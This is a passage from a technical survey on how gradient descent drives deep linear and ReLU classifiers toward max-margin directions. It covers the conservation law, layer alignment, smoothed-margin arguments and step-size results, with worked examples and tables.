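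‖β‖^(2/L) ≤ ‖w‖²/L, or ‖w‖² ≥ L‖β‖^(2/L).

Some choice of weights attains this bound for every β. Pick a unit vector a_l for each hidden layer l and set

- W₁ = ‖β‖^(1/L) a₁ (β/‖β‖)ᵀ,
- W_l = ‖β‖^(1/L) a_l a_{l−1}ᵀ for the layers in between,
- W_L = ‖β‖^(1/L) a_{L−1}ᵀ.

Each a_l meets its own transpose in the product and contributes a factor of 1, so the network computes ⟨β, x⟩. Every layer has squared norm ‖β‖^(2/L), and there are L of them. Therefore

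R(β) = L‖β‖^(2/L).

The construction keeps the norm of the weights small because the layers have equal norms and each layer's output lies entirely along the one direction that the next layer uses. One unit per hidden layer is enough for this, so extra width does not lower the norm needed.

For β = (3, 4), which has norm 5, the cost is 25 with one layer, 2 · 5 = 10 with two and 3 · 5^(2/3) ≈ 8.8 with three. The table adds two predictors with margin 1 on the earlier data set, whose signed points are (2, 1) and (4, 1). The max-margin solution for that data set is (0.4, 0.2).

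| Layers | R(3, 4) | R(0.4, 0.2) | R(0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 8.51 | 8.71 |

Depth can lower or raise R for a given predictor, and it narrows the relative gap between the last two columns from 25% to about 2%. But R increases with ‖β‖ at every depth, so it is always smaller for (0.4, 0.2) than for (0.5, 0). Minimising R under the margin constraints therefore gives the same solution as minimising ‖β‖.

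Much of the formula follows from symmetry, without the inequalities. Replacing W₁ with W₁Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, changes β to Qβ and leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so R depends only on the length of β. Multiplying all the weights by c^(1/L) multiplies β by c and the sum of squared weights by c^(2/L). Together, these facts make R a constant times ‖β‖^(2/L), and the inequalities are needed only to show that the constant is L. The argument requires that W₁Qᵀ be an allowed first layer for every Q. A diagonal layer generally stops being diagonal when multiplied by Qᵀ, and for diagonal and convolutional networks R depends on more than the length of β.

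### Why Theorem 1 needs its own proof

Theorem 4 guarantees only a KKT point for the weights, which need not give a KKT point for β. Theorem 4 and the formula for R are therefore not enough to prove that β approaches the max-margin direction.

A small diagonal network shows what can go wrong. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, take a single training point x = (1, 2) with label +1 and a two-layer diagonal network, so that β_i = u_i v_i. The KKT conditions for the weights are

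u_i = α x_i v_i and v_i = α x_i u_i for i = 1, 2.

The weights u = v = (1, 0) satisfy them with α = 1 and produce β = (1, 0), which has margin 1. In the second coordinate, both equations reduce to 0 = 0. The derivative with respect to each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so two zero weights satisfy the first-order conditions no matter how useful that coordinate would be.

The corresponding problem in predictor space is to minimise |β₁| + |β₂| subject to β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1. Its solution is (0, 0.5), whose ℓ₁ norm is half that of (1, 0). Because the problem is convex, every KKT point is optimal, so (1, 0) is not a KKT point.

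The point is not even a local optimum for the weights. Setting both u and v to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) gives β = (1 − ε, ε/2), which still has margin 1, and reduces the sum of squared weights from 2 to 2 − ε. Yet gradient flow that starts at u = v = (1, 0) converges in direction to the original point, because the gradient in the second coordinate is always zero.

Gunasekar and colleagues had suspected that a stronger version of Theorem 4 could guarantee a local minimum. The example shows that this guarantee cannot hold for every starting point. It could still hold for almost all of them, because the example works only if both weights of the second coordinate start at exactly zero.

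For fully connected networks, Gunasekar and colleagues avoid the problem by proving directly that β satisfies the KKT conditions in predictor space. They need the condition w̄ ∝ J(w̄) q̄ only for the first layer. Let a be the row vector W_L ⋯ W₂ in the limit direction, so that βᵀ = aW₁. The derivative with respect to W₁ then gives

W₁ = k aᵀ q̄ᵀ for some k > 0,

and multiplying on the left by a gives

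βᵀ = k‖a‖² q̄ᵀ.

The factor k‖a‖² is positive, since a = 0 would make β zero and contradict the positive margin. So β is a positive multiple of q̄, which is a non-negative combination of support vectors. After rescaling to margin 1, β meets the KKT conditions of the support vector machine problem and, because that problem is convex, solves it. Depth affects only the factor ‖a‖², which does not change the direction of β, and the proof does not use the formula for R.

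In the diagonal network, the same calculation gives β_i = k v_i² q̄_i. The factor v_i² can differ between coordinates, whereas a fully connected first layer multiplies all entries of q̄ by the same number. The diagonal network's β therefore need not be parallel to q̄, and where v_i is zero the equation does not constrain q̄_i.

Theorem 1 establishes the direction of β but not whether the layers produce it with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In a two-layer network that produces (3, 4) with the minimum sum of 10, doubling one layer and halving the other leaves β unchanged but raises the sum to 21.25. Vardi and colleagues prove that if the total loss falls below 1 at some time during gradient flow on a fully connected linear network, the weights converge in direction to a global optimum of the parameter-space problem, for both the exponential and the logistic loss. In that limit,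 the layers have equal norms, unlike the rescaled layers in the example, and take the rank-one form of the construction above.

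## Fully connected networks: how gradient descent aligns the layers

The weights that produce a given β with the smallest sum of squares have layers of equal norm and rank one, and each layer's output lies along the one direction that the next layer uses. Ji and Telgarsky prove that gradient flow approaches this arrangement, which they call alignment. They use alignment to show that the loss tends to zero and that β approaches the max-margin direction, without the three convergence assumptions of Gunasekar and colleagues. The proof relies instead on a quantity that stays constant during training.

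### The conservation law

Let r = −∇L(β) again be the negative gradient with respect to β. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes layer k at the rate

dW_k/dt = (W_L ⋯ W_{k+1})ᵀ rᵀ (W_{k−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

Multiply the rate for layer k + 1 by W_{k+1}ᵀ on the left, and the rate for layer k by W_kᵀ on the right. Both products equal (W_L ⋯ W_{k+1})ᵀ rᵀ (W_k ⋯ W₁)ᵀ, so

W_{k+1}ᵀ (dW_{k+1}/dt) = (dW_k/dt) W_kᵀ.

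Adding the transpose of each side gives the rate of change of W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} on the left and that of W_kW_kᵀ on the right. The difference

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, proved this for networks that are linear throughout. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that only the two adjacent layers need to be linear, and that the loss can be any differentiable function.

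Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the sum of squared weights leaving one hidden unit minus the sum of squared weights entering it. The diagonal entries add up to ‖W_{k+1}‖² − ‖W_k‖², where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, so this difference is also constant. So if the norm of one layer goes to infinity, the norms of all the others do too, and their ratios tend to 1.

The law follows from a symmetry: replacing W_k with AW_k and W_{k+1} with W_{k+1}A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves β unchanged. The loss is constant along such changes, so its gradient is perpendicular to them, as the equation above states. With a ReLU activation between the layers, which sets negative values to zero, one can still rescale each hidden unit by a positive factor but can no longer mix the units. Du and colleagues prove that ReLU networks correspondingly conserve the diagonal entries.

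### From a single row to rank one

Every matrix W is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where the singular value σ measures how strongly W maps the input direction v to the output direction u. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the σ², and the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest σ. The Frobenius and spectral norms are equal exactly when W has rank at most one.

Suppose the layers are balanced, meaning that the conserved difference is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. The last layer is a single row, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. This matrix equals W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, so W_{L−1} also has rank one, and its output direction matches the input direction of W_L. Repeating the argument down to the first layer shows that all layers have rank one and share one nonzero singular value.

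A random start is not balanced, but the mismatch stays fixed while the weights go to infinity. Ji and Telgarsky prove that at every time

‖W_k‖² − ‖W_k‖₂² ≤ D,

where D depends only on the initial weights:

D = max_k ‖W_k(0)‖² − ‖W_L(0)‖² + Σ_k ‖W_k(0)W_k(0)ᵀ − W_{k+1}(0)ᵀW_{k+1}(0)‖₂.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the sum of all squared singular values except the largest. For the last layer, it is zero. Moving back one layer changes the squared Frobenius norm by a constant and lowers the largest squared singular value by at most another constant. These constants add up to D.

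For example, take two inputs and two hidden units, with W₁ starting as the identity matrix and W₂ as (0, 0). The conservation law gives W₁W₁ᵀ = I + W₂ᵀW₂ at all times, so the singular values of W₁ are √(1 + ‖W₂‖²) and 1. The second stays fixed but becomes negligible relative to the first as ‖W₂‖ grows. The ratio ‖W₁‖₂/‖W₁‖ rises from 0.71 at the start to 0.95 when ‖W₂‖ = 3 and 0.995 when ‖W₂‖ = 10. Here D = 3, while the actual excess is 1.

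Now let u_k be the leading output direction of layer k and v_{k+1} the leading input direction of layer k + 1. By the conservation law, layer k + 1 stretches u_k by nearly as much as the largest singular value of layer k. Its smaller singular values are bounded, so a large stretch is possible only if u_k lies close to v_{k+1} or its opposite. The bound is

⟨v_{k+1}, u_k⟩² ≥ 1 − (D + ‖W_k(0)‖₂² + ‖W_{k+1}(0)‖₂²)/‖W_{k+1}‖₂².

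In the example, this guarantees at least 0.99 once ‖W₂‖ reaches 20. As the norms go to infinity, the ratio of ‖β‖ to the product of the layers' norms tends to 1, and the direction of β approaches v₁ or −v₁, where v₁ is the first layer's leading input direction.

These bounds concern relative imbalance, the size of W_kW_kᵀ − W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} relative to its two terms. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports measurements of it in networks with two and four layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data. From unbalanced starts, the relative imbalance fell during training, but never to the level of a balanced start. Most of this decrease came from growth of the weights, as expected from the conservation law.

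### Why the loss tends to zero

The bounds above become useful only if the weights grow. Ji and Telgarsky prove that they do under the starting conditions given earlier, which are that the gradient is nonzero and the loss is no higher than that of the zero predictor.

Suppose that every layer has norm at most R. Then β is bounded, so the slope of the loss at each training point is bounded away from zero. Every signed point has a positive inner product with the unit max-margin vector ū, which makes ‖r‖ larger than some positive constant. The first layer changes at a rate of length

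‖W_L ⋯ W₂‖ ‖r‖.

This rate could be arbitrarily small only if W_L ⋯ W₂ were, and then β would be close to zero and the loss close to that of the zero predictor. But the loss starts no higher than that value and immediately falls below it. After one unit of training time, the rate therefore stays above some positive number ε(R) while all layer norms are at most R, and the loss decreases by at least ε(R)² per unit time. Since the loss cannot become negative, gradient flow can spend only a finite total time in this region. The largest layer norm therefore goes to infinity, and by the conservation law so do the others.

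Layers with large norms can have a small product. For example, if W₂ = (s, 0) and W₁ has rows (0, 0) and (0, s), the product is zero for every s. But the conserved difference would have diagonal entries s² and −s², so gradient flow from a given start cannot reach such weights once s is large. Alignment ensures that ‖W_L ⋯ W₂‖ is eventually at least half the product of the individual norms. If the loss stayed above some positive value, ‖r‖ would also stay above some positive value, and the first layer would keep changing at a rate bounded away from zero. The loss would then fall without limit, which is impossible, so it must tend to zero.

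This theorem holds for every separable data set and for any loss ℓ(u) that has a continuous negative slope and tends to 0 as u → ∞ and to infinity as u → −∞. The loss does not need an exponential tail. It can equal 1/u for u > 1, for example, and a single layer trained with such a loss can miss the max-margin direction. Alignment therefore does not determine which direction v₁ approaches.

### Keeping the sideways component small

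For the exponential and logistic losses, Ji and Telgarsky prove that β converges in direction to ū if the support vectors span the input space. The result holds for almost all such data sets. The proof compares the component of β along ū with the component perpendicular to it, β⊥.

Moving perpendicular to ū always reduces the product for some support vector. To measure this, let

α = min over unit vectors ξ ⊥ ū of the largest ⟨ξ, z_n⟩ among support vectors z_n.

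For almost all data sets that satisfy the spanning condition, α is positive. Taking ξ = −β⊥/‖β⊥‖ then shows that some support vector z has ⟨β⊥, z⟩ ≤ −α‖β⊥‖.

With the exponential loss, this support vector receives a large weight in the gradient and pulls β back towards ū. Let a = ⟨β, ū⟩ ≥ 0 and let γ be the maximum margin. Measured as an inner product with β⊥, the pull is at least

e^(−aγ) · α‖β⊥‖ e^(α‖β⊥‖).

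Points with x = ⟨β⊥, z_n⟩ > 0 push outwards, but their weights contain a factor e^(−x). Since x e^(−x) is at most 1/e, the total push from N such points is at most e^(−aγ) · N/e. The pull is at least as strong as the push whenever ‖β⊥‖ ≥ (1 + log N)/α. For the logistic loss, the corresponding threshold is 2N/(eα).

The one-layer worked example has signed points (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once, so ū is (1, 1)/√2 and α = 1/√2. The exponential threshold is then about 2.97. The sideways component tends to (log 2)/√2 ≈ 0.49, so the bound is correct but loose.

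In a deep network, β does not follow its own gradient directly, so the proof tracks the first layer. Let Π⊥W₁ be W₁ with the component of each row along ū removed. Gradient flow gives

d‖Π⊥W₁‖²/dt = 2⟨β⊥, r⟩.

Suppose that ‖Π⊥W₁‖ ≥ ε‖W₁‖ at a late time, for some fixed ε > 0. Because the layers are aligned, β⊥ is then at least a fixed fraction of the product of the layers' norms. That product goes to infinity, so β⊥ exceeds the threshold, and ‖Π⊥W₁‖ cannot increase. But ‖W₁‖ grows without bound, so the ratio ‖Π⊥W₁‖/‖W₁‖ eventually drops below ε and stays there. Since ε was arbitrary, the ratio tends to zero, and v₁ approaches ū or −ū. In either case β approaches ū, because β separates the data once the loss is small enough.

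### How restrictive the assumptions are

In the earlier two-layer counterexample with loss exp(−⟨w₁, w₂⟩), training fails only because w₂ is exactly −w₁ at the start. The sum w₁ + w₂ grows and the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks, each at a rate proportional to its own length. Unless the sum starts at exactly zero, it eventually outgrows the difference, and the loss tends to zero. For instance, with one hidden unit and weights −1 and 1.1, the loss starts at about 3.0, above the zero predictor's loss of 1, and still tends to zero.

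Random initialisation often violates the condition on the loss. Changing the sign of the last layer turns β into −β. Because the exponential and logistic losses are convex in β, the two predictors cannot both have a loss below that of the zero predictor. If the distribution of initial weights is symmetric under this change, at least half of all starts violate the condition, apart from ties, which have probability zero. This is a limited problem because the theorem also applies from any later time at which its conditions hold. Once the loss drops below that of the zero predictor, the gradient is also nonzero, and gradient flow must drive the loss to zero.

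The spanning condition excludes many ordinary data sets. The earlier data set with signed points (2, 1) and (4, 1) has one support vector, which spans only a line. The direction (1, −2) is perpendicular to that vector, so α = 0 and the threshold for the pull is infinite. Ji and Telgarsky note that the support vectors need only span the same subspace as the data. For linearly independent training points, which are typical when there are more dimensions than examples, even this weaker condition holds only if every point is a support vector.

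Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, removed the condition for gradient flow. They assume that the total loss starts below ℓ(0), so the network already classifies every point correctly. The 2018 theorem guarantees that training reaches such a loss from its weaker starting conditions. Together, the two results prove that gradient flow converges to the max-margin direction on every separable data set for the exponential and logistic losses.

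For gradient descent, the 2018 proof requires a loss whose slope is at most G in magnitude and changes at a rate of at most b. The logistic loss meets this requirement with G = 1 and b = 1/4, but the exponential loss does not. If the inputs have length at most 1, the step size is the smaller of 1 and

1/(2L²R^(2L−2)(b + G)),

where R exceeds the norm of every layer by at least 1 and increases as they grow. For the logistic loss and R = 10, this is 0.001 with two layers and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ with four.

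Such steps prevent the loss from rising. They do not conserve the matrix difference exactly, but the accumulated error is bounded. In the inequality for the singular values, D becomes D plus twice the initial average loss, and this fixed addition becomes negligible as the weights go to infinity. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence for small, adaptive steps. Ji and Telgarsky leave constant steps and convergence rates for future work. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that training with large steps converges for smooth, nearly homogeneous predictors. That proof needs additional assumptions, including linearly separable inputs, to guarantee that training enters its stable phase.

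### What depth changes along the way

If the layers start balanced, they remain balanced under gradient flow, and β follows an equation of its own. Arora and colleagues derive it for any number of outputs. For a single output it is

dβ/dt = ‖β‖^(2−2/L) (r + (L − 1) r∥),

where r∥ is the part of r parallel to β. To see where this comes from, note that all layers have the same nonzero singular value, ‖β‖^(1/L). The movement of the first layer contributes ‖β‖^(2−2/L) r to the change in β. Each of the other L − 1 layers can only lengthen or shorten β, because the layers below it pass on a single direction, and contributes ‖β‖^(2−2/L) r∥.

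Depth therefore multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the current norm, and multiplies the part along β by L again. At ‖β‖ = 5, a two-layer network moves along β 10 times as fast as a single layer does, and perpendicular to β 5 times as fast. At ‖β‖ = 0.01, the factors are 0.02 and 0.01. The equation does not depend on the number of hidden units.

For L > 2, Arora and colleagues prove that this modified gradient is not the gradient of any function of β if the original gradient is continuous near zero and does not vanish there, so adding a penalty to the one-layer loss cannot reproduce the effect of depth on the path. But β can settle in the same directions as with one layer, because it stops turning when r is parallel to it, and stretching the parallel part of r does not affect whether the perpendicular part is zero. In the example with signed points (1, 0) twice and (0, 1)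 once, the equation implies that the difference between the two entries of β tends to log 2 at every depth.

The effect on speed is easiest to see with a single signed point (1, 0), the exponential loss and a balanced start at β = (0.01, 0). The norm g of β then satisfies

dg/dt = L g^(2−2/L) e^(−g).

The table shows the training time needed to reach three different norms.

| Layers | ‖β‖ = 1 | ‖β‖ = 10 | ‖β‖ = 20 |
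|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1,250 | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 5.1 | 217 | 1.5 × 10⁶ |

The deeper networks start more slowly but later overtake the single layer. The four-layer network reaches norm 20 at time 1.5 × 10⁶, when the single layer has reached 14.2. For large t, the norm in an L-layer network is roughly log t + (2 − 2/L) log log t + log L, so the ratio of the norms at any two depths tends to 1. In data sets with several points, the error in direction typically shrinks like 1/‖β‖. This suggests a rate of 1/log t at every depth, with only a modest advantage for deeper networks. The argument is heuristic because it assumes that the layers are balanced and that the direction has nearly settled.

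Nacson and colleagues prove a version of this rate for gradient descent. For the exponential loss and any depth, the normalised margin of β comes within order 1/log t of its maximum. The theorem requires the three convergence assumptions of Gunasekar and colleagues, and also that the support vectors span the data. Nacson and colleagues suggest that the alignment results might allow weaker assumptions. In their 2020 paper, Ji and Telgarsky still list rates and finite step sizes among the open problems.

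The step-size rule in the 2018 proof removes most of the late acceleration. When the layers are aligned and have norm close to R, ‖β‖ is about R^L, so the rule divides by R^(2L−2), or about ‖β‖^(2−2/L), which is the same factor that depth introduces. Larger steps can be much faster in practice. Nacson and colleagues trained linear networks with one, two and three layers on 600 points from two normal distributions, and dividing the gradient by its length made the margin converge faster at each depth. For a single layer, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* cites proofs that normalised gradient descent and an accelerated method reduce the margin gap to order 1/t and (log t)/t², respectively.

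Arora and colleagues tested their equation on a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 features. A single-layer model trained with the modified gradient closely reproduced the loss curves of two- and three-layer networks, and networks trained similarly whether their hidden layers had 1 unit or 100. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each depth, adding layers slightly slowed training on a squared loss but sped it up considerably on a fourth-power loss. Deeper networks with small initial weights started very slowly. A four-layer network made little visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer network still appeared stuck after 100,000. Starting each layer near the identity matrix removed the delay. These experiments support the equation for β but do not test its predictions for separable classification.

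### Alignment in experiments

Ji and Telgarsky trained a one-layer and a four-layer linear network on synthetic separable data. Both approached the same max-margin decision boundary. In the four-layer network, the ratio ‖W_k‖₂/‖W_k‖ approached 1 in every layer as the loss fell. They also trained a three-layer network on two well-separated circles of points and plotted the data after each layer. The circles flattened with each layer until the points lay close to a line along the next layer's leading input direction. Both experiments illustrate the theorem on data that suit its assumptions, but neither measures a rate.

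In a third experiment, which went beyond the theory, Ji and Telgarsky used stochastic gradient descent to train AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured the same ratio in the three dense layers at the end of the network, using both the default initialisation and one that gave every dense layer a norm of 4. They report ratios much larger than the lowest possible values, which occur when all singular values are equal. Those values are a weak benchmark because a random matrix exceeds them too. The table therefore also gives the approximate ratio for a matrix with independent Gaussian entries.

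| Dense layer | Lowest possible ratio | Gaussian random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 4,096 × 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The alignment was only partial. In *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*, Le and Jegelka (2022) describe the ratio as converging to a value strictly below 1 in some of these layers. The square of the ratio is the leading direction's share of the squared norm, so a ratio of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the squared norm in other directions.

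Le and Jegelka extend the theory to networks with a single output in which only the last few layers are linear. If the signs of the weights eventually stop changing and the norms go to infinity, fully connected linear layers at the end align completely under gradient flow, whatever nonlinear layers precede them. For linear convolutional layers and residual blocks near the output, they prove only a lower bound on the ratio, which they offer as an explanation for the partial alignment in AlexNet. But AlexNet has ReLU activations between its dense layers, where Le and Jegelka show that the full matrix law fails in general. It also has ten outputs, while the rank-one argument starts from a last layer with a single row.

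## Fully connected networks: what general margin theorems add

The 2018 alignment proof depends on the layers being linear. Lyu and Li analyse all networks that are homogeneous in their weights, whatever their activations, and use little more than homogeneity and the exponential tail of the loss. For fully connected linear networks, their theorem and later work based on it describe the limits of both the weights and β, and cover training with a constant step size.

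### A margin that cannot fall

Lyu and Li assume that at some time the total training loss ℒ is below ℓ(0), which is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the logistic loss. Ji and Telgarsky later used the same condition in their 2020 paper.

The normalised margin can still fall after that time. One example is a single layer trained by gradient flow on the exponential loss from β = (5, 5), where the data are ten copies of the signed point (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). The normalised margin starts at its maximum of 0.707, but β₁ at first grows ten times as fast as β₂, so the margin drops to about 0.604 before it recovers.

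Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed margin. For the exponential loss it is

log(1/ℒ) / ‖w‖^L.

If m is the smallest of the products y_n⟨β, x_n⟩, then ℒ lies between e^(−m) and N e^(−m), so the smoothed margin is below the normalised margin by at most (log N)/‖w‖^L. In the example, the smoothed margin starts at 0.368 and has risen to 0.523 when the normalised margin is at its lowest.

The proof that it never falls is short. Let ρ = ‖w‖ and let m_n be the product for example n. Euler's identity for homogeneous functions gives

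ρ dρ/dt = L Σ_n e^(−m_n) m_n ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ),

where the inequality holds because no term e^(−m_n) exceeds ℒ. The loss falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖², which is at least (dρ/dt)². Hence

d/dt log log(1/ℒ) = ‖dw/dt‖² / (ℒ log(1/ℒ)) ≥ L (dρ/dt)/ρ = d/dt log ρ^L.

The numerator of the smoothed margin grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as the denominator. Movement perpendicular to w adds to ‖dw/dt‖² but not to dρ/dt, so the smoothed margin strictly increases whenever the direction of w changes.

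The smoothed margin at any time after fitting is thus a lower bound on every later normalised margin. Lyu and Li deduce that the loss tends to zero and the weights go to infinity. Gunasekar and colleagues had to assume that the loss tends to zero and that the margin stays positive in the limit. For gradient flow, both follow if the loss is sufficiently low at some point in training.

The theorem also shows that the loss falls in proportion to 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and ‖w‖ grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L), which agrees with the growth of ‖β‖ calculated in the previous section for a single data point.

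### From limit points to a limit

The inequality also limits how much the direction can turn. The squared speed of w/‖w‖, measured with respect to log ρ instead of time, has a finite integral, so there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction barely moves. At those times the gradient is nearly parallel to the weights, which is nearly the KKT condition of the parameter-space margin problem. Lyu and Li prove that every limit point of w/‖w‖ (a vector that the direction keeps returning arbitrarily close to) is a positive multiple of a KKT point.

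This does not prove that the direction converges. If the direction moved at speed 1/s, the integral of its squared speed from 1 to infinity would be finite, but the distance travelled, the integral of 1/s, would be infinite. The direction could therefore keep drifting, ever more slowly, as it does in Lyu and Li's circling example.

Ji and Telgarsky closed this gap in 2020 by assuming that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure. This is a family of sets closed under operations such as union, complement and projection, whose members on the real line are finite unions of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the family. Definable functions cannot oscillate endlessly. For example, the sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many isolated points.

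The condition is mild. Wilkie proved in 1996 that one such structure contains all polynomials and the exponential function. The entries of β are polynomials in the weights, so every deep linear network satisfies the condition. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) lists ReLU activations, max-pooling and residual connections among the other definable components.

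Ji and Telgarsky use definability to derive a lower bound on the gradient of the smoothed margin. This bound implies that the remaining length of the path of w/‖w‖ is at most a constant times Ψ(a − γ̃), where γ̃ is the current smoothed margin, a is its limit and Ψ is a continuous increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. The path therefore has finite length, so the direction converges.

They also prove that, for networks with locally Lipschitz gradients, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the weights converges to the same direction as the weights. In a fully connected linear network, the first layer's part of this negative gradient is aᵀrᵀ, where a = W_L ⋯ W₂ and r is the negative gradient with respect to β. This matrix and W₁ converge in direction to the same rank-one matrix, so r also converges in direction. Gunasekar and colleagues had assumed that r converges in direction, and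 this was the hardest of their assumptions to defend.

### The smallest weights that achieve the margin

For fully connected linear networks of any depth, Ji and Telgarsky conclude that whenever gradient flow starts with ℒ < ℓ(0), there are unit vectors v₁, …, v_{L−1} such that

W_k/‖W_k‖ → v_k v_{k−1}ᵀ for every k,

with v_L = 1 and v₀ equal to the unit ℓ2 max-margin vector ū. The product of the layers therefore converges in direction to ū, without the spanning condition of the 2018 proof. That proof relied on a fixed threshold for the sideways component of β, whereas the 2020 proof needs only the limiting directions.

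The condition on the starting loss is strict because ℒ is a sum over the training examples. With 50,000 examples and the logistic loss, the average loss must be below about 0.000014. But the 2018 theorem has weaker starting conditions, and it guarantees that gradient flow started under them reaches a loss this low.

The limit is also a global optimum of the parameter-space problem, by the theorem of Vardi and colleagues mentioned earlier. Their proof uses the rank-one form of the limit, but the KKT conditions alone lead to the same conclusion. At a KKT point, each layer satisfies

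W_k = (W_L ⋯ W_{k+1})ᵀ qᵀ (W_{k−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ,

where q is a non-negative combination of support vectors. This is the formula for the layer's rate of change under gradient flow, with q in place of r. The algebra behind the conservation law then gives

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = W_kW_kᵀ,

so the layers are exactly balanced, and therefore have rank one, equal norms and matching directions. The first layer's condition makes β the max-margin predictor β̂. The sum of squares is then L‖β̂‖^(2/L), the smallest possible value. In a fully connected linear network, every KKT point is a global optimum.

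There are many such optima, because the hidden directions v₁, …, v_{L−1} can be any unit vectors. The starting weights influence which optimum training approaches, but not the direction of β.

For linear networks with missing or shared weights, the same conclusion can fail, as in the two-layer diagonal example with β = (1, 0). Vardi and colleagues prove a weaker result for all such networks. Each layer of the limit is optimal given the other layers, so improving the limit requires changing at least two layers at once.

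### A ReLU network that misses even a local optimum

With a ReLU activation, the guarantee fails even for two fully connected layers. Vardi and colleagues take the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, ⟨w₁, x⟩) + v₂ max(0, ⟨w₂, x⟩).

Suppose that initially v₁ is positive, the first unit is active on both inputs, and the second is active on neither. The second unit then receives no gradient, so its weights stay fixed while those of the first go to infinity. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limiting direction has w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and all other weights zero, so its squared weights sum to 8.

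A linear network trained on the same data approaches the direction of β = (0, 4), which also requires a total squared weight of 8 with two layers. This is optimal for the linear network, but the ReLU network can reduce the total to about 3.88 by using one unit for each input. The ReLU network's limit is not a local optimum, because if the second unit takes over a little of the output on the second input, the first unit's squared weight falls by about twice as much as the second unit's rises.

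Standard random initialisation produces such starts with positive probability. If the inputs point in nearly opposite directions, the ratio of the limit's norm to the optimal norm can be arbitrarily large.

### Starting from a high loss

The theorems above describe training after the network has fitted the data. *Faster Directional Convergence of Linear Neural Networks under Spherically Symmetric Data* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2021) analyzes deep linear networks from the start of training, with no condition on the initial loss, but under strong assumptions. The loss is the expected logistic loss over inputs from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as a standard Gaussian, and the label is the sign of ⟨v, x⟩ for a fixed unit vector v. The layers must also start exactly balanced.

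The angle θ between β and v then follows the equation

dθ/dt = −(c₀/π) ‖β‖^(1−2/L) sin θ,

where c₀ is the average length of the inputs projected onto a plane. The angle always decreases, unless β starts at zero or points exactly opposite to v. In the latter case β shrinks towards zero without turning. From every other balanced start, β converges to the direction of v and its norm goes to infinity.

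For two layers, the equation for the angle θ does not depend on the norm ‖β‖. With inputs spread uniformly over the unit circle and a starting angle of 143°, the angle falls to 90° at time 3.5 and to 1° at time 18. With more layers, β turns more slowly when ‖β‖ is small. The norm may decrease at first, and while it does, Lin and colleagues guarantee only a polynomial rate. Once the norm begins to increase, 1 − cos θ shrinks at least exponentially.

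These rates are much faster than the 1/log t rate for finite data sets, but they depend on the distribution. Some of its inputs lie arbitrarily close to the correct boundary and always have an appreciable loss. The component of the gradient perpendicular to β therefore does not shrink as ‖β‖ grows, whereas on a finite separable data set it eventually becomes exponentially small. The result also gives no information about margins, because the distribution has a margin of zero.

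### Constant and large steps

Lyu and Li extend their theorem to gradient descent for networks that are twice continuously differentiable away from zero, which includes all deep linear networks but not ReLU networks. Once the loss is below the threshold, a sufficiently small constant step size is enough. For fully connected linear networks, every limit point of the weights' direction is a KKT point, every KKT point produces the max-margin predictor, and that predictor is unique. The direction of β therefore converges to ū under gradient descent too, even if the layers' hidden directions kept drifting.

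The 2018 theorem uses steps that shrink as the weights grow, but the curvature of the loss suggests that this is unnecessary late in training. For the signed point (1, 0) and a balanced four-layer network with one unit per hidden layer and ‖β‖ = 20, the largest curvature with respect to the weights is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, because the exponentially small loss outweighs the growth of the weights. Classical stability analysis allows steps up to 2 divided by the curvature, or about 3 million, while the 2018 rule for the logistic loss allows about 0.00003.

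Lyu and Li's theorem permits step sizes that grow like 1/ℒ, up to logarithmic factors. They tested such a schedule on convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data, the normalised margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 for a constant learning rate of 0.01. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the networks are nonlinear and the training used stochastic gradients.

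Much less is known about steps so large that the loss oscillates. According to *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, results on the implicit bias of neural networks still concern gradient flow or steps small enough for the loss to fall steadily. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) find in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* that even for a single layer, where the limit direction is known, large steps can leave sideways components that persist at any finite time.

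### Adam and Muon

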